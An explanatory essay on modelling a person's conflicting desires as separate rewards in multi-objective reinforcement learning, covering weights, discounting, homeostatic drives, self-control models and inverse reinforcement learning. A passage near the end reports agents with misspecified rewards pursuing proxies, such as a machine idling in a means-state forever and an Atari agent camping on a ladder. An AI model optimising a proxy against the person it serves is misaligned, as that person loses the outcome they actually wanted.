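# Conflicting human desires as separate rewards, and how a learner reconciles them

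## What does it mean to give each desire its own reward?

People often have conflicting desires. A student with an exam next month may want to pass it but also want to spend tonight watching a series. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn from experience to collect as much reward as possible, provides one way to describe such a conflict precisely. We can represent each desire as a separate numerical reward, then work out how a learner could choose one action when the rewards favour different ones. The learner may represent the student's own mind, which makes the result a psychological theory, or it may be a machine that watches the student, estimates what she values and acts for her.

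### The basic vocabulary

An agent is whatever makes the choices. At each step it is in some state, which is everything about the situation that is relevant to the choice. For example, it is eight in the evening, the laptop is open, and the exam is thirty days away. The agent takes an action, such as starting an episode. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a numerical score for what just happened. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. "Study on weekdays and watch on Saturdays" and "always watch" are both policies.

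Reward in this sense is the number that defines what the agent is trying to achieve. It need not be a prize or a pleasant feeling. A programmer usually writes down a machine's reward, but nobody can look up a person's, so any reward that a researcher ascribes to her is a hypothesis.

The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, and most versions of the theory make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. If a step is one day and the factor is 0.9, a reward of 5 counts as 5 today, 4.5 tomorrow and about 3.6 in three days. With a factor of 0, only the next reward counts, while a factor close to 1 gives substantial weight even to rewards many steps away.

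The last term is the action value, also called a Q-value. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes a given action now and follows a given policy afterwards. An agent needs this quantity because the action with the best immediate reward can lead to less reward later. Going to bed early brings little reward tonight but more tomorrow, and the action value counts both. The action value also depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards, so an hour of study tonight is worth more to a student who will keep studying than to one who will stop.

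### From one reward to a reward vector

In the standard set-up, the agent receives one number as its reward at each step. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a version in which the agent receives a list of numbers instead, one for each objective. The list is called the reward vector, and each entry is a reward component, which scores outcomes by one desire only. The agent still has states, actions and a policy, but its reward totals and action values are now lists too.

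The student's evening can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Watching the series scores 4 for enjoyment and 0 for exam progress. Studying scores 1 for enjoyment and 5 for progress. Progress earns its score on the evening the student makes it, which leaves delay aside for now.

The series is better on enjoyment and studying is better on progress. Both are Pareto-optimal, which means that no available option improves on them in one component without losing in another. A third option, tidying the desk, scores 1 and 2. Studying gives just as much enjoyment and more progress, so the student can rule out tidying without knowing her priorities. She does need to know them to choose between studying and the series because, as Roijers and colleagues point out, with several objectives one cannot say which policy is best without further information about how to prioritize them.

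Weights supply that information. Let w be the weight on enjoyment, somewhere between 0 and 1, and let 1 − w be the weight on progress. Multiply each component by its weight and add up:

- Watching scores 4w + 0(1 − w), which is 4w.
- Studying scores 1w + 5(1 − w), which is 5 − 4w.

Watching wins when 4w is greater than 5 − 4w, that is, when w is above 0.625.

| Weight on enjoyment | Watching | Studying | Choice |
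|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 3.0 | study |
| 0.60 | 2.4 | 2.6 | study |
| 0.625 | 2.5 | 2.5 | tie |
| 0.65 | 2.6 | 2.4 | watch |
| 0.80 | 3.2 | 1.8 | watch |

Suppose the student's weight on enjoyment rises from 0.60 on Monday to 0.65 on Tuesday. She studies on Monday and watches the series on Tuesday, although no desire has changed. The series still gives 4 of enjoyment, studying would still give 5 of progress, and progress still carries 35% of the weight. Her roommate might wrongly conclude that she has stopped caring about the exam, or that the series has got better. A much larger shift in weight can also leave her behaviour unchanged. If her weight on enjoyment climbed from 0.10 to 0.60, the roommate would see her study every night and notice no difference.

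### Components, weights and the rule that combines them

That calculation has three separate parts. Each component scores the options by one desire. The weights set how much each component counts relative to the others. The combination rule, here "multiply and add", uses the weights to turn the list of scores into a single number. Researchers call any such rule a scalarization, and Roijers and colleagues define it as a function that takes the list of totals and the weights as separate inputs.

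A change in any of the three can change what the student does. If she grows tired of the series and its enjoyment score drops from 4 to 2, the tipping point rises from 0.625 to about 0.83, so with a weight of 0.7 she goes back to studying. Her desire has changed, or at least what satisfies it has, while the weights have stayed the same.

The rule for combining the components matters as much as the components themselves. Suppose that the student judges each evening by its worst weighted component instead of by the sum. Watching the series always scores 0, because it does nothing for the exam. Studying scores above 0 at every weight strictly between 0 and 1. So she studies every night, and the tipping point at 0.625 disappears, even though the components haven't changed. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and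 Pihlakas, who want machines to handle conflicts between a single person's values, also break the process into steps. They multiply each component by a scaling factor, apply a curve that makes losses count more than gains, and then add the results.

Components and weights are harder to separate from each other than from the rule, because a weight means nothing until someone fixes the scale of the component it multiplies. If we score progress out of 50 instead of 5, studying yields 1 for enjoyment and 50 for progress, and the tipping point rises to about 0.94. The student still makes the same choices, and only the units have changed. A claim that a person "puts 60% weight on enjoyment" is therefore suspect if it doesn't give the scales.

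With hunger, it is unclear whether the weight on food changes or the food component does. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, cite evidence that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in valuing options, reflects a higher value for food when an animal or person is hungry. They describe this as a shifting exchange rate between drives, which makes it a change of weights. But a modeller could equally let the food component depend on the state, so that a sandwich scores 2 after lunch and 8 before it. A weighted sum contains only the product of weight and component, so the two descriptions predict the same choices. Which one to use is partly up to the modeller, who then has to use it consistently.

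### Two different learners

In the psychological use, the learner is a model of the student. Its components are claims about what motivates her, and the model succeeds if it reproduces her behavior, including putting off studying until the last week if that is what she does.

In engineering, the learner is a machine that sees some of the student's behaviour, infers her rewards from it and then acts on her behalf, perhaps by choosing what appears on her screen at eight in the evening. Inferring the rewards that would explain someone's behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. The machine's estimate of the student's rewards can differ from her actual rewards. Copying her behaviour faithfully is also no longer the obvious aim, since she may not want the machine to help her put things off.

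Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, make a closely related distinction between a subjective case, in which the agent pursues its own preferences, and an objective case, in which a designer wants the agent to pursue the designer's preferences. They add that the designer and the agent may not observe the same things. The difference is large in the student's case, because she knows whether she enjoyed the episode, while the machine may register only that it played to the end.

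The same equation, with a weight of 0.65 on enjoyment, can therefore be either a claim about a person's mind, which is true or false, or a setting in a machine, which is good or bad for her.

### One number as the default

Most work in reinforcement learning uses a single reward. The principle behind this is the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximizing the expected total of one number received over time. In 2021, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further and argued that maximizing reward is enough to account for intelligence in general. They recognized that agents have several objectives, but said that a single reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", a passage Vamplew and colleagues quote in their reply.

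The default view is compatible with the student wanting two things. Roijers and colleagues read it as the claim that one can always convert her problem into one with a single reward. To do this, one chooses a combination rule and its weights, then defines a new reward whose total matches the combined score. With a weight of 0.5, the series gets a reward of 2 and studying gets 3, and the separate components are no longer needed.

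With a weighted sum, the components can be combined each day or totaled separately over many days and then combined. Both methods give the same result if the weights stay fixed and the components share one discount factor. Suppose the student studies tonight and watches tomorrow, with a discount factor of 0.9. Enjoyment totals 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 and progress totals 5, so weighting each total by 0.5 gives 4.8. Combining the components each evening with the same weights gives 3 tonight and 2 tomorrow, and the discounted total is again 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8.

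Researchers dispute whether a single summed reward is always enough. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* offers proofs that it isn't, Bowling and colleagues work out which conditions a person's preferences would have to meet for it to be enough, and Murphy thinks the answer depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Even if the hypothesis is right, there are good reasons to keep the components separate.

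One reason to give each desire its own reward is that the learner can then explain its behaviour. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a household robot that has smashed a vase. Asked why it didn't swerve, a robot with a single reward can report only that swerving would have lowered its expected total by 3.451, which doesn't show the owner what went wrong. A robot with separate rewards can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then locate the mistake. Perhaps the robot overestimated the risk to the dog, an error in one component. Or perhaps its estimate was right but it gave too much weight to a small chance of a harmless bump, an error in the trade-off.

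When the learner is a model of a person, this extra detail can make the model too flexible. If the modeller can pick a new weight for every evening, the model can fit any sequence of studying and watching, for example with weights of 0.60 on Monday, 0.65 on Tuesday and 0.60 on Wednesday. Such a fit explains the choices only if something other than the choices themselves, such as tiredness or the date of the exam, predicts when the weight will change.

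Another reason is to infer what somebody values in a form that carries over to new situations. Suppose a machine has watched the student study every evening and has summarized her choices as two numbers, 3 for studying and 2 for the series. Then the university cancels the exam. The machine can't work out from those numbers how her choice will change, so it will keep predicting study until it sees her do otherwise. A machine that had learned the components could set progress to 0 for both options, compare 4 with 1, and predict the series on the first night. Vamplew and colleagues argue more generally that an agent that has only observed one combined reward has no basis for adapting when that reward changes significantly. The advantage depends on the machine having found the right components, and choices alone may not be enough to determine both components and weights.

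The most practical reason to keep rewards separate is that people's priorities change. Hayes and colleagues use the example of a daily journey, in which a traveller balances time, cost, comfort and reliability, and balances them differently on the morning of an important meeting. A planner with one fixed reward has to work out its policy again from scratch, whereas one that has kept the components can prepare several policies in advance and switch between them. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) makes the same point about action values: once a learner has them as vectors for all combinations of weights, a new weighting requires no further computation. The preparation takes more work, as Roijers and colleagues acknowledge, because the learner has to find a whole set of policies instead of one. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski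 and colleagues, 2026) lists ten desirable properties for machines that keep learning throughout their working lives, including the ability to revise trade-offs between competing objectives as priorities change.

Separate components also guard against a poor first guess at the weights. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of the same engineering task, engaging a vehicle's clutch quickly and smoothly. The earlier study got acceptable results with a single reward that captured both aims implicitly. The later one tried several ways of combining the two aims and found some better policies. A single reward might also have produced those policies, but this one case shows that engineers can settle for a mediocre trade-off without knowing it because they never saw the alternatives.

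Roijers and colleagues note that people can find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose from a set of actual alternatives, so they suggest that a system should sometimes compute the reasonable options and let the user pick. For example, most students could choose between two timetables for the coming month, but few could say whether their weight on enjoyment is 0.60 or 0.65.

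## How can enjoyment now and a later goal be written as rewards?

So far, the student has received her reward for exam progress on the same evening she studied. Usually the enjoyment comes tonight and the benefit of studying comes later, so a model of her conflict must specify how delay affects each reward. Researchers disagree about the source of the conflict and have built four main kinds of model. The source could be the shape of discounting, a difference in patience between two desires, the rise and fall of needs, or the effort of resisting temptation.

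All four are models of a person. A machine that watches her also needs such a model, because it can't infer her rewards from her choices without assuming something about how the rewards produce the choices.

### One reward under hyperbolic discounting

With a constant discount factor, each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Someone who prefers a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one a month in advance will therefore still prefer it when the smaller one becomes available.

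Hyperbolic discounting shrinks a reward by a smaller proportion for each extra day of delay, rather than by a constant one. It multiplies a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply the person discounts. If k is 1 and d is in days, one day's delay halves a reward, but moving it from day 30 to day 31 reduces it by only another 3%. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the standard example, in which a hyperbolic discounter takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. With k at 1, the first comparison is 100 against 55, and the second is about 3.23 against 3.44. The two options tie when the $100 is nine days away, and the agent abandons its plan to wait once the $100 is closer than that.

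There is only one desire in that example, for money. To bring in the student's conflict, we can give each option an immediate payoff and a delayed one, as Evans and colleagues do for restaurants. Keep the earlier scores but let exam progress pay off a day late. Watching the series then pays 4 at once and nothing the next day, while studying pays 1 at once and 5 the next day. With k at 1, her valuation of the same evening changes as it approaches:

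| When she considers the evening | Watching | Studying | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week before | 0.50 | 0.68 | study |
| The day before | 2.00 | 2.17 | study |
| That evening | 4.00 | 3.50 | watch |

This gives a fairly exact definition of a tempting option as one that gives most of its reward at the start, so its value rises sharply just before she can have it. A student with a constant discount factor below 0.6 might also watch, but she would have planned to watch all along.

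The formula applies whether or not she foresees the reversal. Evans and colleagues distinguish two types of agent using the example of two people who set out to find a place to eat, both preferring a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to the café, which passes the doughnut shop, and ends up eating doughnuts. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Mathematically, they differ only in how they predict their own later choices. Alice assumes that when she reaches the shop she will still measure delays from the present moment, whereas Beth correctly predicts that the delay will reset to zero at each future step. If there were no detour, Beth would either settle for a nearer doughnut shop straight away or, if she liked the café enough, walk past the shop, having correctly predicted that she could.

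Many economists use a simpler formula with much the same effect. In quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away is multiplied by βδ^t, where δ is an ordinary discount factor and β is an extra factor, below 1, applied to everything that isn't immediate. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, set δ to 1 and study how β affects a naive agent. Suppose β is one half and a project takes 1 unit of effort today and 4 tomorrow, with a reward of 7 at the end. Today the effort looks like 1 + 2 = 3 and the reward like 3.5, so the agent starts. Tomorrow the remaining effort counts as the full 4 while the reward still looks like 3.5, so the agent quits and the first day's work is wasted.

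The same arithmetic produces procrastination. Kleinberg and Oren adapt a story by the economist George Akerlof, who had a package to post and every day decided to post it the next day. Suppose the job takes 5 units of effort, each day of delay loses him 1 unit, and today's effort feels twice its real size. Doing the job now feels like 10 units and doing it tomorrow feels like 6, including the delay, so he waits. The next morning the comparison is the same. After ten days he has lost 10 units putting off a job that takes 5, and he still has to do it. A deadline would help him by removing the option to keep waiting, but removing options in this way can never help an agent whose preferences are consistent over time.

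### Two components with their own discount factors

Hyperbolic discounting puts the inconsistency into the discounting itself. It can also come from two components that are each perfectly consistent.

Suppose one component has a discount factor of 0.5 and the other 0.9. Both components score one prize at 8 and another at 10, and the second prize always arrives one step after the first. The person values each prize at the average of its two discounted scores.

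| Steps until the 8 arrives | Value of the 8 | Value of the 10 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 7.00 | take the 8 |
| 1 | 5.60 | 5.30 | take the 8 |
| 2 | 4.24 | 4.27 | wait for the 10 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.57 | wait for the 10 |

At every distance, the impatient component values the 8 more and the patient component values the 10 more. This is because the extra step of waiting cuts the 10 to 5 for the impatient component but only to 9 for the patient one. When the 8 is available now, the impatient component's margin is 3 points and the patient component's is 1. Each step of distance halves the impatient component's margin but reduces the patient component's by only a tenth, so from two steps out the patient component determines the choice, even though the weights stay at one half each. This is one case of a general theorem about unequal discount factors.

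A mixture like this can be impossible to distinguish from hyperbolic discounting by a person's choices alone. Averaging over all discount factors between 0 and 1 in equal shares gives exactly 1/(1 + d), the hyperbolic curve with k at 1. With only two factors, the match is rougher. The mixture of 0.5 and 0.9 values a reward at step 11 at about 0.90 of the same reward at step 10, and this ratio never rises above 0.9 at any delay, while a hyperbolic ratio keeps climbing towards 1. So if the sooner prize were 9.5 instead of 8, the two-factor person would take it at any distance, but the hyperbolic discounter would switch to the later prize of 10 once the prizes were more than 18 steps away.

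Because the student's components also score different things, her preference should reverse only when the options serve different desires. Suppose enjoyment has a discount factor of 0.5 and a weight of 0.65, progress has a discount factor of 0.9, and progress again pays off on the evening she makes it. That evening, watching scores 2.6 and studying 2.4, as in the earlier table. A day earlier, studying scores 1.9 and watching 1.3, because enjoyment has lost half its value and progress only a tenth. If she instead chooses between a film worth 8 tonight and one worth 10 tomorrow, she compares 8 with 5 and takes the sooner film, and she would have made the same choice a month ago. Under a single hyperbolic curve, she would reverse here too.

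A learner can use several discount factors without averaging them. *The Gamma-Ensemble* (Reinke, 2018) describes a learner made of several modules, each with its own discount factor and policy. The learner switches between these policies when the task changes. While it follows one module, it discounts by a constant factor, so discounting alone does not make it reverse its preferences.

### Drives with set points

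Neither model allows for the student watching the series because she has worked for three days and needs a rest. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) offers a theory in which need determines reward. The body has a set point for each quantity it regulates, such as temperature or blood sugar. The drive is how far the body is from its set points, and an action's reward is how much it lowers the drive.

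In a simple version, the drive is the square of the deficit. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) uses this form for simulated animals with two nutrients to balance. An animal that is 3 units short of food has a drive of 9. One portion cuts the deficit to 2 and the drive to 4, so it earns a reward of 5. Second and third portions of the same size earn only 3 and 1. A fourth would overshoot the set point and earn −1.

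We can try the same numbers on the student, although Keramati and Gutkin's evidence concerns bodily needs in animals, not leisure. Suppose she is 3 units short of rest, an episode supplies one unit, and an hour of study is always worth 4. She watches one episode, which earns 5, and then studies, because a second episode would earn only 3. A weighted sum with fixed scores would have her either watch or study until bedtime. Here, the effective weight on rest falls as the evening goes on, and a modeller can predict the fall from how long she has rested, without fitting a new weight to each choice.

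Keramati and Gutkin's full formula also lets needs interfere with each other. It raises each deficit to a power n, adds the results, and takes the m-th root of the sum, with n greater than m and m greater than 1. With n at 4 and m at 2, an animal that lacks only food gets the same rewards as before. But if it is also 3 units short of water, the first portion of food lowers the drive from about 12.7 to 9.8 and gives a reward of 2.9 instead of 5. This fits experiments they cite in which hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and a calcium shortage reduces the appetite for phosphorus. The effect depends on combining all the needs into one drive. If each need has its own drive and its own reward, thirst leaves the reward for food at 5. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) also sets out this arrangement.

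The diminishing returns also make the animal cautious. From a deficit of 3, one certain portion is worth 5, while a coin toss between two portions and none is worth 4 on average.

In this theory, some impatience is useful because discounting later rewards keeps the body near its set points. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal could let its deficit grow from 3 to 5, for a reward of −16, and then eat its way back to zero, for a reward of 25. The total is 9, the same as for eating at once. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting yields only 6.5, so the animal eats at once. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, given discounting, the policy that collects the most reward also minimizes the discounted sum of deviations from the set points.

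An animal can't wait for digestion to learn whether eating helped, so Keramati and Gutkin suppose that it estimates the fall in drive from taste and smell. They use this to explain an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to operate a green key for water, and the experimenters then made that key useless and introduced a yellow one. Animals that got water in the mouth from the yellow key soon took to it, but those that got the same amount directly in the stomach never did. Saccharin tastes sweet but supplies no calories, so the animal makes the opposite mistake and overestimates its benefit. So enjoyment and benefit can differ even when a single drive is supposed to produce both.

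Most of this support comes from simulations that reproduce known findings, and the exponents are free parameters that the authors chose to get the right qualitative patterns. Still, an experimenter can test the theory cleanly by feeding an animal and checking whether food then motivates it less.

### Planners, doers and the cost of resisting

The models so far contain no effort of will. The student takes her best option, and if that is studying, she does it without strain. In 1980 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that people sometimes behave as if they had two selves, one wanting clean lungs and the other adoring tobacco (quoted in *"Eyes Open" Self Control*). A year later Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin turned the idea into a formal economic model with a "planner" and a "doer". The planner cares about the longer run and tries to restrain the doer, which the Royal Swedish Academy of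 Sciences (2017) describes as myopic.

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control*, develop a version in which restraint takes effort. In a simple case with the student's numbers, her planner uses a daily discount factor of 0.9 and values watching at 4 and studying at 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The doer cares only about this evening, when studying means giving up 3 points of enjoyment. If the effort of restraint subtracts 0.3 for each point given up, studying is worth 5.5 − 0.9 = 4.6 and she studies. If it subtracts 0.6, studying is worth 3.7 and she watches.

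Suppose the effort of self-control is 0.6 per point, but she can commit herself in the morning, say by leaving her laptop with a friend. Committing doesn't reduce the doer's reward in the morning, so it takes no effort and she does it. She therefore chooses study if she decides in the morning but the series if she decides in the evening, even though her planner has a constant discount factor. Fudenberg and Levine use the model to explain this apparent inconsistency, as well as the experimental finding that temptation is harder to resist when the mind is busy with something else. For a student trying to remember a long number, the effort may in effect rise from 0.3 to 0.6 per point.

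The morning commitment also points to a weakness in the model. A completely myopic doer cares only about the current period, so deciding to resist one period before the episode starts takes no self-control. This is true whether the modeller sets a period at a day or a minute. In *Timing and Self‐Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) acknowledge that the standard model is far too sensitive to the timing of decisions, and even to extra periods in which nobody acts. They show that the problem disappears if the short-run self looks a little way ahead. They also add a mental resource, so that how hard self-control is depends on how much of it the person has used recently.

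Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, reach a similar place without splitting the person in two. They begin with her preferences over menus, by which they mean the sets of options she could face later. Every option x has a commitment utility u(x), which is how much she would value it if it were the only thing on offer, and a temptation utility v(x), which measures its pull in the moment. The value of a menu A is

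U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over everything on the menu. She picks the option with the highest u + v, and the menu loses value according to its most tempting item, whether or not she takes it.

Take a salad with u = 5 and v = 0, and a cake with u = 2 and v = 2. A menu with only the salad is worth 5 + 0 − 0 = 5. If the menu has both, she picks the salad, which scores 5 + 0 = 5 against the cake's 2 + 2 = 4, but the menu is worth 5 − 2 = 3. A menu with only the cake is worth 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. She eats salad from either of the first two menus, but she would give up as much as 2 units of utility, the cost of self-control, to have the one without cake.

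If the cake were more tempting, with v = 4, it would score 6 and she would eat it. The menu with both would then be worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as the cake alone, so having the salad available would not help her.

Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a person's choices between menus fit this formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Three are versions of standard assumptions in economics. The new one, called set betweenness, requires that if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, she likes the combined menu no more than A and no less than B. They point out that this rules out some plausible kinds of temptation. Ten different cakes might be harder to resist than one, but in their formula only the most tempting cake counts. Fudenberg and Levine's basic model satisfies the same axioms, though they argue that accounting for the effect of a busy mind requires relaxing them.

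The formula can also be written as a reward vector whose first component is u(x) and whose second is v(x) minus the highest v on the menu. The second component is zero if she gives in and negative if she resists. With both dishes available, salad scores 5 and −2, for a total of 3, and cake scores 2 and 0, for a total of 2. Unusually, the reward depends on something she didn't choose. A learner that records only what she ate will miss this, so the modeller has to include the menu in the state.

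### Telling the four apart

The basic versions of the models predict different outcomes if we change one thing about the student's evening and keep the rest the same.

| Change | One hyperbolic reward | Two discount factors | Drives | Costly self-control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She decides well in advance | choice can reverse | choice can reverse | no reversal if her needs stay the same | choice can reverse |
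| She is fed or rested first | no effect | no effect | food or rest loses its pull | no effect |
| Someone removes a temptation she would have resisted | no gain | no gain | no gain | she is better off |
| She has a long number to remember | no effect | no effect | no effect | she gives in more often, in the dual-self version |

A preference reversal alone is weak evidence for any one model, since three of the four produce one and the drive model can also imitate it. Gul and Pesendorfer open their paper with somebody who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning, when she isn't hungry, but craves a hamburger at noon. She may crave it because it is now close or because she now needs food. A large late breakfast would distinguish between these explanations, because it would remove the need for food without changing the timing.

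Removing a resisted temptation is the most informative change. In a later paper, *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) argue that both their model and quasi-hyperbolic discounting can account for preference reversals, but only theirs allows for self-control. A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter pays to avoid the cake if she expects to eat it, but has no reason to pay if she expects to choose the salad anyway. In practice, it's hard to establish what somebody would have chosen. She may not be sure herself, in which case paying to avoid the cake is a form of insurance. This is a problem for field studies of people who pay for commitment, because the payment alone doesn't show whether they fear giving in or dislike having to resist.

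Some of the differences can't be tested. Bénabou and Pycia, in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, show that Gul and Pesendorfer's preferences can be re-expressed as a costly conflict between a planner and a doer. So we can't tell from someone's choices between menus whether they have one self that finds resistance unpleasant or two selves in conflict. A real student can also be tired, impatient and short of willpower on the same evening.

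### When the later goal is only a means

All of these models need a list of what the person wants, and the long-term entries are often things like money, fitness or exam progress. Most people want money largely for what it buys, so a modeller who gives money its own reward treats a means as an end.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can turn out when the learner is a machine acting for someone. Its example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability ε. Success leads to the instrumental state, where the reward is −1. From there the agent can stay as long as it likes, receiving −1 at each step, or move to the terminal state, where it receives a large reward M. It then returns to the common state and has to wait again. The person wants the highest average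 reward per step, which the agent achieves by continuing to move through the states.

Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. An agent that always moves averages about 0.97 per step. Suppose the machine's reward function is correct except that it assigns 5 to the instrumental state, a twentieth of the real goal's value. Under this faulty function, an agent that always moves averages about 1.03, while one that stays in the instrumental state averages 5. The machine therefore stays there forever, and the person gets −1 at every step, the worst possible average.

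They prove a more general result for this three-state example. They say that a reward function conflates means and ends if, apart from shifts and changes of scale, it blends the true reward with the value of each state, which includes the reward expected later. For any share of value above zero in the blend, if M is large enough and ε small enough, the policy that looks best under the blended reward has an average true reward of −1. This happens because the real goal is hard to revisit and the agent can freely repeat an unpleasant step on the way to it.

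Exam preparation has both features to some extent. Revision is a chore she can repeat every night, while the exam comes rarely. A machine that treats hours of revision as good in themselves could keep putting off the exam so that the revision can continue.

This mistake can occur even when the designer is careful. Marklund and colleagues describe an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She might like vegetables, or she might dislike them and eat them for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook more vegetables, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream. A common method of learning rewards from people's choices assumes that they compare only the rewards within each stretch of behaviour, but people also consider where each stretch will lead. Marklund and colleagues prove that if Alice chooses this way between single steps, the method learns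 the value of each state and treats it as the reward, even with unlimited data.

The theorem about severe failure covers only the three-state example, and the authors expect that real cases will seldom fit their strict definition of conflation. They cite a milder case from a 2018 study of Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there, apparently because it was rewarded for being close to the goal.

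The answer is less clear for a model of a person, because means can become ends. Marklund and colleagues mention the evolutionary explanation of why the desires for food and play seem to be built in, although they serve genetic fitness only indirectly. Similarly, someone who has saved for thirty years may now like having savings for their own sake. One way to find out is to ask whether she would keep saving if the money could no longer buy anything she wanted. If so, the model should include money as a separate reward component; otherwise, it should include money only as a means to other rewards.

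## What do people's choices reveal about the weights?

The student's roommate can see what she does each evening, but not the rewards behind it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers those rewards from her behaviour. The definite numbers it produces can, in some settings, predict fairly well what a person will do next. Whether they also describe what she wants depends on assumptions that no one can test by observing her behaviour.

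### Estimating a weight from twenty evenings

In the student's original scores, watching the series gives 4 for enjoyment and 0 for the exam, while studying gives 1 and 5. Suppose the roommate sees her study on 14 evenings out of 20. If the weight were fixed and she always chose the option with the higher weighted score, she would do the same thing every evening. So the roommate has to allow for error in her choices.

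Researchers usually assume that people are more likely to choose better actions, but don't always choose the best one. The softmax rule formalizes this by making the probability of an action proportional to exp(ηQ), where Q is the action's value and η is how reliably the person picks the better option. At η = 0 the person chooses at random, and as η grows they come closer to always choosing the best action.

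With two options, only the difference between their values matters. If w is the weight on enjoyment, studying is ahead by 5 − 8w, so

P(study) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η(5 − 8w))).

The roommate can now ask how probable the 20 evenings would be under each possible weight. This probability is the likelihood. If p is the chance of studying on any one evening, it equals p¹⁴(1 − p)⁶. The last step is to find the weight that makes it largest. With η at 1, some candidates compare as follows:

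| Weight on enjoyment | Chance of studying on a given evening | Likelihood, relative to the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 86% | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 73% | 0.95 |
| 0.52 | 70% | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 55% | 0.39 |
| 0.65 | 45% | 0.08 |

The estimate is 0.52, though 0.50 fits almost as well.

The roommate can estimate the student's weight precisely only because she sometimes errs. A student who never erred would reveal only which side of 0.625 her weight was on. But to estimate the weight from her lapses, the roommate has to know how error-prone she is. If η is 2, the same 20 evenings give a weight of 0.57, and if η is 0.5, they give 0.41. All of these pairs of η and weight predict studying on 70% of evenings, so to tell them apart, the roommate would also have to watch her choose between other options.

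Researchers rarely know the component scores in advance either. They usually estimate one number per component, which combines the component's weight and scale.

### Walking across a virtual room

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, applied this method to 25 people walking. Each wore a headset that showed a room of 8.5 by 7.3 metres with a path on the floor, blue spheres as targets and red cubes as obstacles. Everyone did four tasks: following the path, following it while avoiding the obstacles, following it while collecting the targets, and doing all three. They did each task four times, with a new layout each time. Nobody earned money. Walking into a target set off a fanfare and walking into an obstacle set off a buzzer, but only when the task involved that kind of object.

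The model has one module for the path, one for targets and one for obstacles. Each module has a reward r and a discount factor γ, and assigns a value of rγ^d to a step that leaves the walker at distance d from an object. The model adds these values over all the objects in the room and picks one of 16 directions by softmax. To fit the model, the researchers tried many combinations of discount factors and solved for the best-fitting rewards under each. Solving for the rewards cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the best solution.

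They then checked whether values from the simpler tasks could predict those in the combined task. They took the target values from the path-and-targets task and the obstacle values from the path-and-obstacles task, and averaged the path values from both.

| | Target | Obstacle | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, fitted to the combined task | 0.180 | 0.422 | 0.398 |
| Reward, predicted from simpler tasks | 0.177 | 0.415 | 0.408 |
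| Discount factor, fitted to the combined task | 0.768 | 0.679 | 0.936 |
| Discount factor, predicted from simpler tasks | 0.773 | 0.689 | 0.928 |

The table gives the size of each reward, omitting the minus sign on the obstacle reward. The three sizes add up to 1, so one can read them as weights, but they are misleading without the discount factors. Right beside the walker, an obstacle counts for slightly more than a piece of the path (0.422 against 0.398), but three steps away it counts for much less (0.13 against 0.33). The claim that walkers "care most about obstacles" would therefore be true only at very close range.

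No prediction is off by more than 0.010, which is good evidence that people carried the same components from one task to another, at least on average. The figures are means over 25 people, so the errors for individuals could be larger. The values for objects that the instructions had made irrelevant varied between tasks.

The researchers also fitted the model to three of a person's walks and used it to predict the fourth. In the combined task, its predicted direction was off by 27.65 degrees on average, compared with 51.09 degrees for a model with no modules and a single fixed discount factor, and the 90 degrees expected from random guessing.

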